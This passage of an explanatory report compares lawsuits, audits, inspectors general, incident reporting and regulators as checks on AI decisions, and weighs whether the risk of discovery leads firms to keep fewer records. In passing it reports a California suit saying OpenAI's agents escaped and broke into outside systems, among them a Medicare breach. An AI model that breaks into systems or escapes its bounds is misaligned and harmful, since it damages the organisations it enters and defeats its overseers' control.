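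A protective order might keep much of this confidential, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help somebody repeat it. OpenAI could also settle before producing most of it. If the list became public, organisations on it could learn that an agent had entered their systems and consider claims of their own. Disclosure would be of little use to a patient or job applicant, because the suit concerns safety in testing rather than decisions about individuals.

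### Does the fear of discovery mean fewer records?

Organisations whose records can be used against them have an obvious reason to keep fewer. There is good evidence that some companies do this with messages. The New York Times reported in 2024 that in 2008 Google had set employees' chats to disappear by default, in a memo that mentioned its legal and regulatory troubles. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), executives who learned that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating their business moved to Signal the next day and turned on automatic deletion. The judge allowed an adverse inference against them.

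AI companies could draw a similar lesson from California's lawsuit. OpenAI searched its logs and told the state how many incidents it found, and that number is now in the complaint. A company that had searched less would have had less to admit. But California also blames OpenAI for ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents had escaped, so it is also risky for a company not to search.

Some of the evidence on the other side comes from medicine. Schwartz found that many hospitals had become more open with patients about errors and used lawsuits to find weaknesses in their own procedures, although people had long assumed that the threat of malpractice suits made hospitals secretive. Good records can also help an organisation defend its decisions.

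Companies also need logs to find out why an AI agent failed. They lose less by deleting employees' chats, because employees can usually remember what they agreed.

Nobody appears to have measured whether lawsuits reduce the logging of AI decisions. Any effect is probably strongest for records that an organisation can do without, such as candid messages and the minutes of an AI oversight committee, and weaker for agent logs. A model's drafts and estimates fall in between, since a company can use them and then throw them away. For those records, a retention rule would work better than relying on the company's own interest in keeping them.

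### Other ways to check AI decisions

| Method | What it can cover | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Everyone a system handles, including people who never complain | On a schedule, such as once a year | The organisation often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Inspector general | An agency's programmes and its contractors | Usually months or years | Separate from the agency's managers, but the president can remove federal ones |
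| Incident reporting | Events that the company notices and the law defines as incidents | Days, once someone notices | The company reports on itself |
| Regulator's demand for documents | A company's practices, without any known victim | Weeks for first answers; longer if the company resists | Independent of the company, but dependent on political priorities |
| Lawsuit | Records relevant to a claim that survives dismissal | Usually months or years | The challenger chooses the questions, and a judge settles disputes |

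Audits are by far the best of these at finding a small bias spread over many people, because the auditor can look at every outcome. They are poor at explaining why one person was refused. An audit also covers only what someone commissioned it to test. New York City's annual hiring audits, for example, test for race and sex bias but not for age bias, the basis of Mobley's group claim.

Inspectors general can obtain most of their own agency's files without suing. The 2022 review of insurers' denials was possible because reviewers could examine cases that patients had never appealed. The review came out almost three years after the denials, so it was no faster than a lawsuit. The independence of inspectors general has also suffered since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

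Incident reporting is potentially the fastest check. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The definition focuses on catastrophic risks and on deaths or injuries, so it would almost certainly exclude a false tip in a spam folder. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it told the agency. A broader version of the rule would have shortened that delay, but no reporting deadline would have made the company notice the breach sooner.

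Regulators can act when no victim knows enough to sue. California's Department of Justice has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Duball mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. But regulators choose which cases to pursue, and the federal job discrimination agency has stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints. An applicant who believes that a hiring model disadvantages older people can now get evidence of this only by suing.

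Parliaments can get records released more quickly than legal challenges can. After a senator's request, Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach on 23 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's email. The pages show how officials and the company responded, but they don't include the agent's logs, which OpenAI holds.

A lawsuit is most useful when the decision is about one person or when the government made it. The humanities scholars did not need an inspector general or regulator to take an interest in their grants. Their lawyers could make Justin Fox explain under oath why he had accepted particular answers from ChatGPT, whereas an auditor would have had no reason to ask him about the Colfax documentary.

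Lawsuits also go further when another investigator has already gathered some of the evidence. The Senate, for example, had compiled UnitedHealth's denial rates, which the patients could not have done themselves.
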